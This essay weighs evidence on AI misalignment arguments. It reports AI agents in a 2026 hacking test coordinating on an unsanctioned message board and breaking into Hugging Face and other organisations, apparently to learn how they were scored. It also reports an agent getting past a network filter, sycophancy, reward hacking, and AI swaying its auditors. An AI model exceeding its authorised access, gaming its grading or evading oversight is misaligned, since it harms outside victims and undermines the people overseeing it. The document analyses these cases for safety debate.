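Yudkowsky answered the charge of unfalsifiability before Barnett and his co-authors made it. His 2024 dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* features a salesman for a fraudulent investment fund. Everyone who has withdrawn money after two years has received 144% of what they put in. The salesman says these returns alone prove that the next investors will do equally well, and that anyone who doubts it prefers theory to evidence.

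A philosopher in the dialogue replies that the salesman has a theory too, that the money came from honest profits. A fraudster would also pay the early investors, to attract new ones. The payments are about equally likely on both theories, so an investor has to decide between them using other knowledge about how people make money and how they steal it.

The salesman then complains that the philosopher's theory is unfalsifiable, because the philosopher can't say whether the fund will collapse within two years. Yudkowsky answers by comparing two beliefs about a coin. A single toss has an even chance of disproving the belief that the coin always lands heads, and no chance of disproving the belief that it is fair. But nobody should conclude that coins always land heads just because that belief is easier to refute.

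This is a good answer to anyone who reasons that AI will never destroy the world because it hasn't yet. It is less effective against Barnett and his co-authors, who have their own theory. They argue that evolution could shape human behaviour only through the genome, which holds very little information, while engineers adjust every number in an AI system directly. They therefore expect training to resemble upbringing more than evolution. Children raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest, for example, will mostly grow up to condemn it. One commenter doubted that engineers have such precise control, because they make all those adjustments with a simple rule and a rather crude measure of success, both of which would fit easily into a genome.

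Barnett and his co-authors also use a parable, in which a colleague brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague might be planning to poison everyone, but it would be absurd to suspect this without specific evidence. They say it is likewise absurd to suspect friendly chatbots of hiding murderous goals.

The two stories have the same structure but lead to opposite conclusions. In each, someone behaves well and may or may not have a hidden motive. We distrust the fund because regulators have seen many frauds that looked just like it, and we eat the cookies because hardly any colleagues are poisoners. Both judgments rely on base rates from experience with people, which don't apply to superhuman AI, so we can't use either story to determine which of the two situations we are in.

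Still, the fraud suggests a better test than waiting, because an accountant could inspect the fund's books. The AI equivalent would be to examine a system's internal workings to find out what it is pursuing, which would let people tell the two theories apart before either one's predictions came true. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier complains that they leave some premises unexplained. Yudkowsky and Soares will have to say more exactly which goals they expect to find, and in which systems, before anyone can design such a test.

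### Whether GPT-4 refuted a prediction

The clearest candidate for a failed prediction about AI behavior concerns AI systems' grasp of human values. In an old essay by Yudkowsky, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse, who tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fiction about AI goes. Modern language models seldom make mistakes of that kind. If you ask GPT-4 how to rescue someone from a fire, its answer reflects that you want the person alive and unhurt.

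Barnett asked in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) whether people at MIRI should therefore think that giving AI the right goals is easier than they had believed. Their usual reply is that they never doubted a clever AI would understand what people value, and that the difficult part is making it care.

Barnett agrees that they always said this, and he asks readers not to accuse them of having said the opposite. But he thinks the reply leaves out a problem between understanding human values and caring about them, which MIRI called value identification. The problem is to produce something that can take a description of any outcome and report how good people would consider it. An AI that merely understood human values wouldn't solve this, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett thinks GPT-4 comes close, because anyone can ask it about an outcome and get roughly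 the answer an average person would give. Soares had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

MIRI also appears to have expected events to happen in a different order. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another writer's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Anyone who believed that would expect computers to master language only shortly before they became extremely dangerous. Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted such good language abilities so early. Barnett suspects that they thought values would be hard to specify partly because they expected language models to arrive too late to help.

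Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "human values". The phrase can mean the judgements ordinary people make, or what people would want after learning everything relevant and thinking about it for a very long time. GPT-4 imitates the first well, but nobody has shown that a language model can identify the second. Barnett answers that Yudkowsky's essay about the burning building concerns the judgements a person's own brain would make, so the first, easier standard is the fair one for that essay.

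Another difficulty is that a judge that is reliable in ordinary cases may become unreliable when a powerful system optimizes for its ratings. If an AI searches billions of possible outcomes for the one that GPT-4 rates highest, it may find one that exploits a flaw in GPT-4's judgement. The flattering version of ChatGPT is a mild example. People can judge reasonably well whether an answer is helpful, but when OpenAI trained a model to please them, it learned to flatter them.

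This looks like a mistake about which parts of the problem were hard, not a missed prediction of catastrophe. How much it matters depends on how hard a person thought each part was. Suppose someone gave a 50% chance that people would solve value identification and, if they did, a 30% chance that they would also make AI care about those values. They would put the overall chance of success at 15%. If GPT-4 convinces them that the first problem is solved, that estimate doubles to 30%, and their belief in the argument's second premise falls from 85% to 70%. Someone who had already given value identification a 95% chance would move only from 71.5% to 70%. People at MIRI now say they were closer to the second position, but their older writing suggests that some of them should have changed their minds more than that.

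### The agent attacks of 2026

Since Barnett and his co-authors published their essay in November 2025, AI systems have shown more alarming behavior than flattery. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

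There were other cases. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, The Next Web reported on simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked to. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, it completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

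People had foreseen this general kind of failure for decades. A commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist to ride towards a goal. They rewarded it for approaching the goal but didn't punish it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. In 2004, a Lego robot that was supposed to follow a track learned to go back and forth along one straight section. The commenter argues that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for warning about such behaviour, because engineers had documented it before he founded MIRI. Barnett and his co-authors themselves name this kind of failure as one of the most plausible risks from AI.

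None of the warnings usually quoted in this dispute described this particular form of attack, in which hundreds of agents organised on a message board to learn how someone was grading them. The attack fits the unknown-route argument better than the cyclist's circles do, because the agents got past barriers and gained access to other people's computers as a means to another goal. MIRI's claim about motives implies behaviour of this kind. A reader who gave that claim a 30% chance before the attack, and who thinks the attack was twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, should now give the claim about a 46% chance. But the agents were far from superhuman, and nothing in METR's conclusion suggests that they wanted to harm people.

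The aftermath is also relevant to whether trial and error works. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI contained them, and in August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. Then on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's own tests.

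Barnett and his co-authors could say that people saw the problems and stopped before anything irreversible happened. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the victim noticed first and that a related failure followed within ten weeks. Both are right about the events, and the evidence will get better as engineers try to fix the same faults in stronger systems.

### Lakatos on new facts

One failed prediction seldom settles whether to abandon a theory. As the philosopher Imre Lakatos explained in his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, scientists who get a surprising result can nearly always keep their central theory by changing some other assumption. Lakatos therefore judged a research programme, a series of theories with the same core, by what happens after such changes. A programme is progressive if it leads people to predict new facts and some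 of the predictions come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit facts that others have discovered.

Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed an unseen planet to reconcile an orbit with Newton's laws. Both proposals were reasonable, but only the first led to a discovery. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws implied, so he proposed that another planet was pulling on it. Astronomers looked where he told them to and found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the predicted one, and Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Einstein eventually explained Mercury's orbit with a different theory of gravity.

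The unknown-route argument rests on three premises. Its supporters can keep these while changing their assumptions about who will build advanced AI, how, and in what order its abilities will appear. Yudkowsky did this when advanced AI came from companies with enormous amounts of computing power, not from the small team he had pictured. His programme has mostly absorbed facts about how AI is built after others discovered them. Its predictions about how capable agents would behave have been better, though many engineers who don't expect a catastrophe made similar ones.

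The optimists' theory has to pass the same test. If they explain each new intrusion as a fault that engineers will fix, without saying how many such faults would change their minds, they too are explaining facts after the event instead of predicting them. They could predict, for example, that the rate of unrequested attacks in the AI Security Institute's simulations will fall with each generation of systems. Defenders of the unknown-route argument could predict that it will rise, or that it will fall only when systems can detect that they are being tested.

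Lakatos thought it could be rational to keep working on a degenerating programme, since it might recover, but he wanted its supporters to be honest about its record of successes and failures. Neither side has kept a proper record so far. The table lists some observations of systems weaker than superhuman AI that would distinguish the two views, if people commit to them in advance.

| What to observe | Would count for the unknown-route argument | Would count against it |
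|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Fixes that worked on weaker systems fail on stronger ones, and new fixes take longer to find | The same fixes keep working over several generations |
| Behaviour in tests | Systems behave clearly worse when they can't tell that someone is testing them | Systems behave equally well either way |
| Internal workings | Methods for reading a system's goals find harmful ones that its behaviour had hidden | Methods that reliably detect goals planted on purpose find none in ordinary systems |
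| Unneeded access | Agents with harmless tasks increasingly break into systems they have no permission to use | Agents leave such systems alone even when breaking in would help them |
| Supervision | Stronger systems regularly get past people and weaker AI systems that are guarding them | The guards keep winning as the gap in ability grows |

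## Whether misses about misuse bear on superhuman misalignment

Many of the false alarms that critics cite were about misuse. People expected forgers to swing elections with fake videos, amateurs to make viruses with a chatbot's help, and criminals to hack into systems they couldn't before. In each case a person uses AI to do harm. The unknown-route argument is about a superhuman system with goals its makers did not intend, so a failed warning about forgers may have no bearing on it. Whether it does depends on why the predicted harm didn't happen, and the reasons differ from field to field.

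### Deepfakes in the elections of 2024

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made picture, recording or video of something that never happened. In January 2024, at the start of a year full of national elections, the World Economic Forum called misinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying false information that "could destabilize societies". This was a caution with no probability attached, so it doesn't qualify as a missed prediction. But newspapers printed many similar warnings, and readers could easily have come away expecting a disaster.

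Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who doubt that anyone can give a useful probability of extinction through AI, had predicted that deepfakes would not cause a disaster in that year's elections. Their *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, covers every case that WIRED magazine had collected from those elections around the world. In 39 of the 78, nobody was trying to deceive anyone. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from their government. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

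The best-known fake of the year was a phone call that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to ask people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. PolitiFact reported that a street magician made it in 20 minutes for $1. But a human impersonator could have recorded the same message.

WIRED's list is short and surely incomplete, but the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reached similar conclusions from its own monitoring. By May 2024 it had found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since the start of 2023, according to TechInformed. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarizing the institute's research, noted that the American campaign that autumn produced much more viral AI disinformation, though still a moderate amount. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told Parliament in January 2025 that there was "no conclusive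 evidence" of a meaningful effect on any 2024 result. This doesn't rule out an effect, because one video's influence on a national vote is very hard to measure.

Researchers disagree about why so little happened. Kapoor and Narayanan think misinformation is limited by demand, because people mostly believe and share falsehoods that fit what they already think, and a misleadingly edited clip works as well for that as a deepfake. During the American campaign, one fact-checking project found seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI-made ones. Stockwell likewise found that people who watched deepfakes often already agreed with the message.

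*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a different explanation. It finds that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to flatter their own side, because they fear legal trouble and damage to their reputations. The Biden call fits this account. The consultant who ordered it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and PolitiFact notes that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

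If low demand limits the harm, better AI won't change much. If the people who make political content held back because they feared the consequences, the harm could come as soon as they stop being afraid.

### The midterms of 2026

By 2026 American campaigns seemed much less afraid to use AI. Spending on AI-generated political ads rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million before the midterm elections of 3 November, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. In March, The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported that strategists and other experts thought such ads were working. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, but the Democrats won by a landslide. In Texas, James Talarico beat Ken Paxton, whose campaign had released an AI-generated video that showed Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon.

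These results are limited evidence that the ads failed. Many polls had predicted the landslide, and the ads may have made some defeats narrower. Paxton had also won his party's primary earlier in the year, after an AI-generated ad showed his rival dancing with a Democrat. The view that the ads failed comes from strategists and analysts interviewed for KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), none of whom had measured the effect.

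The midterms also tested mockery more than deception. One of the best-known ads put four left-wing politicians in a Trojan horse. The Wesleyan Media Project, which compiled the figures, found its examples through news reports, AI disclaimers and signs of AI in the ads it tracks (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026), so it would probably have missed a fake good enough to fool everyone.

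Foreign campaigns had trouble finding an audience. The research firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts got most of their attention from within their own circles. AI companies had set up teams to watch for election abuse, but one researcher told CNA that it was too early to say whether such safeguards had worked.

By then, the warnings had also shifted to other threats. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes attempts to lower turnout and to plant false information where chatbots will pick it up. A poisoned chatbot would have misled few voters, at least in the midterms. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election.

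Someone who expected deepfakes to decide national elections should be less confident after 2024 and 2026. The two elections are also some evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation, because campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024 and it still had little visible effect.

### Novices in a virus laboratory

In biology, the fear is that a language model could teach an amateur to make a dangerous virus. Models do very well on written tests of virology, but making a virus also takes practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help with the practical part. In the trial, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known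 genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to work out which materials they needed.

A random half of the participants could use the internet but no language models. The rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

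So few people succeeded in either group that the trial can't rule out a large effect. The result is compatible with models cutting the chance of success to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or multiplying it by 2.6. Models did seem to help people make progress. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with models got through. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

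Participants struggled with the physical work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands. The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but they still can't do the physical work. The trial is therefore already a poor guide to how good a model's advice is, but it may remain a fair guide to how much an amateur can do with good advice.

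The trial measured whether models help beginners with part of the work, so it also doesn't show that a predicted attack failed to happen. A real attacker might be an expert, or might fail at a later stage that the trial left out.

### Persuasion and hacking

AI is already more persuasive than human experts, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss a British policy question by text with either an AI system or a human, and measured how far their agreement moved on a 100-point scale. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to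 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write replies of 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

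These results are compatible with the quiet elections, because a persuasive chatbot is of little use to a campaign if few voters will talk to it. The participants had agreed to a conversation, and a typical one lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most voters would give a campaign's chatbot.

A list of false alarms about AI would have gone out of date fastest in hacking. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it named automated phishing as one of the dangers. The worry still looked overstated in February 2024, when OpenAI reported that its models gave state-backed hackers only limited help beyond what ordinary software offered. But in November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. This is Anthropic's own account, and only a few of the break-ins succeeded. By the following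 summer, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

In 2024, the world's computers were safe from this kind of attack only because the models were not yet good enough to carry it out. A critic who counted the warnings about hacking as failures then would have had to withdraw the example within two years.

### Five claims in the misalignment argument

The third premise of the unknown-route argument is that superhuman AI could get its way against human resistance. This premise contains several claims, and the misuse record affects them differently. If we separate them, the argument depends on five claims.

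| Claim | What the misuse record contributes |
|---|---|
| People will build superhuman AI | Misses caused by weak models show that it hadn't arrived yet |
| It will probably have goals its makers did not intend | Nothing direct |
| It will resist correction | Very little, apart from the experiments on persuasion |
| Society's other defences will fail | Some reassurance, where institutions or practical obstacles stopped the harm |
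| People won't get to learn from smaller failures first | Some reassurance, where people noticed an abuse and responded in time |

Evidence about weak models becomes outdated as models improve. A wrong genetic sequence from a chatbot in 2025 shows what models could do in 2025. Anyone who expects the hazard to rise with capability already expected early models to be fairly harmless, so the error is little evidence against their view.

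The record of missed predictions about misuse isn't evidence about whether training gives a superhuman system the goals its makers want. If a deepfake had swung the 2024 American election, we would have learned that forgers can do great damage with AI, but nothing about those goals. By conservation of expected evidence, if a successful forgery wouldn't have made someone more worried about an AI's goals, the forgeries' failure shouldn't make them less worried.

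Persuasion could, however, make a misaligned system harder to correct. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that such a system could influence the people who audit it. Lack of an audience limits what persuasive AI can do in elections, but auditors have to read what the system writes. An easy precaution would be for auditors to insist on short, slow answers, which removed AI's advantage over the debaters in the same experiments. Nobody knows if that would work against a much more capable system, or one that chose its few words more carefully.

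Critics can best use the record against the last two claims. Suppose Farah gives the five claims chances of 90%, 70%, 80%, 70% and 80%, each assuming the ones before it. Her estimate of catastrophe is their product, about 28%. The record of the elections persuades her that society is more robust than she had thought, so she lowers the chance that its defences fail from 70% to 60%, and the chance that people can't learn in time from 80% to 70%. Her estimate falls substantially, to 21%, without any change in her view of AI's goals.

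Farah should make that change only for misses she can trace to resilience. The Biden call qualifies because the authorities found and punished the people responsible. The biology trial partly qualifies. Hacking in early 2024 doesn't qualify, because models at the time were too weak to test anyone's defences.

### The same people and the same habits

A failed warning about misuse might also count against the misalignment argument indirectly, by making the people who gave it less credible, though only some of them also warn about misalignment. The World Economic Forum and the newspapers that worried about deepfakes are not the source of the unknown-route argument. Soares leaves misuse out of his estimate of more than 90%, so an election that deepfakes didn't disrupt is no reason to lower it. The objection applies more to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have warned about both dangers. Someone who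 believes in misalignment mainly because these companies do should trust them somewhat less if their warnings about misuse turn out to be exaggerated. Their record on misuse is mixed, since their warnings about hacking now look fairly accurate.

People who disagree might still share a habit of thought. Those who feared deepfakes focused on what the technology could make and seldom asked who would want the results or how the results would reach them. Kapoor and Narayanan found the same pattern in alarms over GPT-2, Meta's release of a language model in 2023, and photo-editing tools on phones. They trace the worry back to a 1912 bill that would have made it a crime in the United States to edit someone's photograph without consent.

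The Sable story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book partly shares this weakness, since hardly anyone in it reacts to what Sable does. The failure of the fears about deepfakes to come true is therefore a reason to be more suspicious of the story. That suspicion extends to the unknown-route argument only if the reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for its premises have the same fault.

### From capability to harm

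Most importantly, both kinds of warning assume that capability quickly turns into harm. People who feared deepfakes reasoned that fakes would change elections once anyone could make a convincing one, and people who fear superhuman AI reason that a clever enough system will be able to overpower everyone. If the assumption was wrong about elections, it may also be wrong about superhuman AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor develop the general case for this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. Before an invention has much effect, companies have to turn it into products, and other organisations have to adopt those products and reorganise their work. This took decades with electricity, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades with AI. They also think people will let an AI system make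 important decisions only after it has proved reliable at less important ones, so people would probably notice a system's bad goals early. They prefer to defend against misuse at the point where the harm would happen. An email filter, for instance, can stop a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are some evidence against this, but they don't refute it, because changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice and many people give to charity without AI persuading them.

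Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, another review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, applies a similar idea directly to superhuman AI. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that such a system might need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. The review argues that living things, like elections and wars, are too complex for anyone to predict, however intelligent, so even a brilliant designer would have to run experiments, which are slow and often fail. It also notes that the physicists and codebreakers who helped win the Second World War needed a government's resources to use their ideas, and that Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge.

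The biology trial is weak evidence for this view, since models that outperform experts on written tests didn't enable many beginners to finish the work. Hacking is evidence against it, because the gap between capability and harm closed within about two years. An AI system that can write an attack can usually also carry it out, since the whole operation takes place on computers and requires no manual skill or receptive audience. The record therefore doesn't support a general rule that capability turns into harm slowly, because the speed depends on what else the harm requires.

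Some of the obstacles that stopped human misusers may not stop a superhuman system with the wrong goals. Clumsiness in the laboratory stopped most of the amateurs, but a system with money could hire trained technicians. A lack of demand for falsehoods protects elections, but a system trying to seize control of computers or factories wouldn't need voters to agree with it. Fear of prosecution presumably wouldn't restrain a machine, though the prospect of being switched off might. The need for slow experiments is more likely to remain an obstacle, because it comes from the subject, whoever is studying it. A system would have to hide its experiments for as long as they took, or disguise their purpose and have people run them.

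Understanding AI's remaining defence is that people would have AI on their side too. A weak chess player who copies moves from the same program his opponent is using has about an even chance of winning. In the same way, people could use rival systems against a hostile one. This is a good reply to anyone who pictures one AI against an unaided humanity. But it works only if the other systems do what people want, so it depends on the claim about goals, which the misuse record can't help settle.

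Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the comparison because they doubt that lessons from weaker systems will carry over to one that could kill everyone. Kraus reports that they liken relying on such lessons to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. The misuse record suggests that people can adapt when individual failures are small, but we can't infer from it whether a superhuman system's failures would start small.

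Some critics draw a much stronger conclusion from the record. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that after 60 years without runaway self-improvement or lethal misalignment, the evidence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about catastrophe in the near future. That update is legitimate but very small, because no superhuman AI existed in those years.

### Successful warnings about misuse

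Warnings about misuse are weak evidence for or against the misalignment argument, whether they prove right or wrong. When hackers used Claude for spying, the harmful goal was the hackers' own. The same would be true if a terrorist made a virus with a chatbot's help. Either event would show that AI had become more capable and that some defence had failed, so Farah could reasonably raise her estimates for those claims, but she should keep her estimate for unintended goals at 70%. If the spying campaign led her to raise her estimate that society's defences would fail from 70% to 80%, her total would rise from 28% to 32%.

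People who worry about misalignment can't consistently count every disaster involving AI as support for their side, as they are sometimes tempted to do, while dismissing every false alarm about deepfakes as irrelevant. Because Soares leaves misuse out of his estimate, neither failed predictions about forgers nor successful predictions about hackers bear on it.

Whether a harmful incident is evidence about misalignment depends on whether a person asked for the harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a hacking test, but nobody had told them to attack that company, so the attack is evidence about the goals that training produces. If a criminal had ordered the same break-in, it would have been evidence only about what AI can do and how well people can defend themselves.
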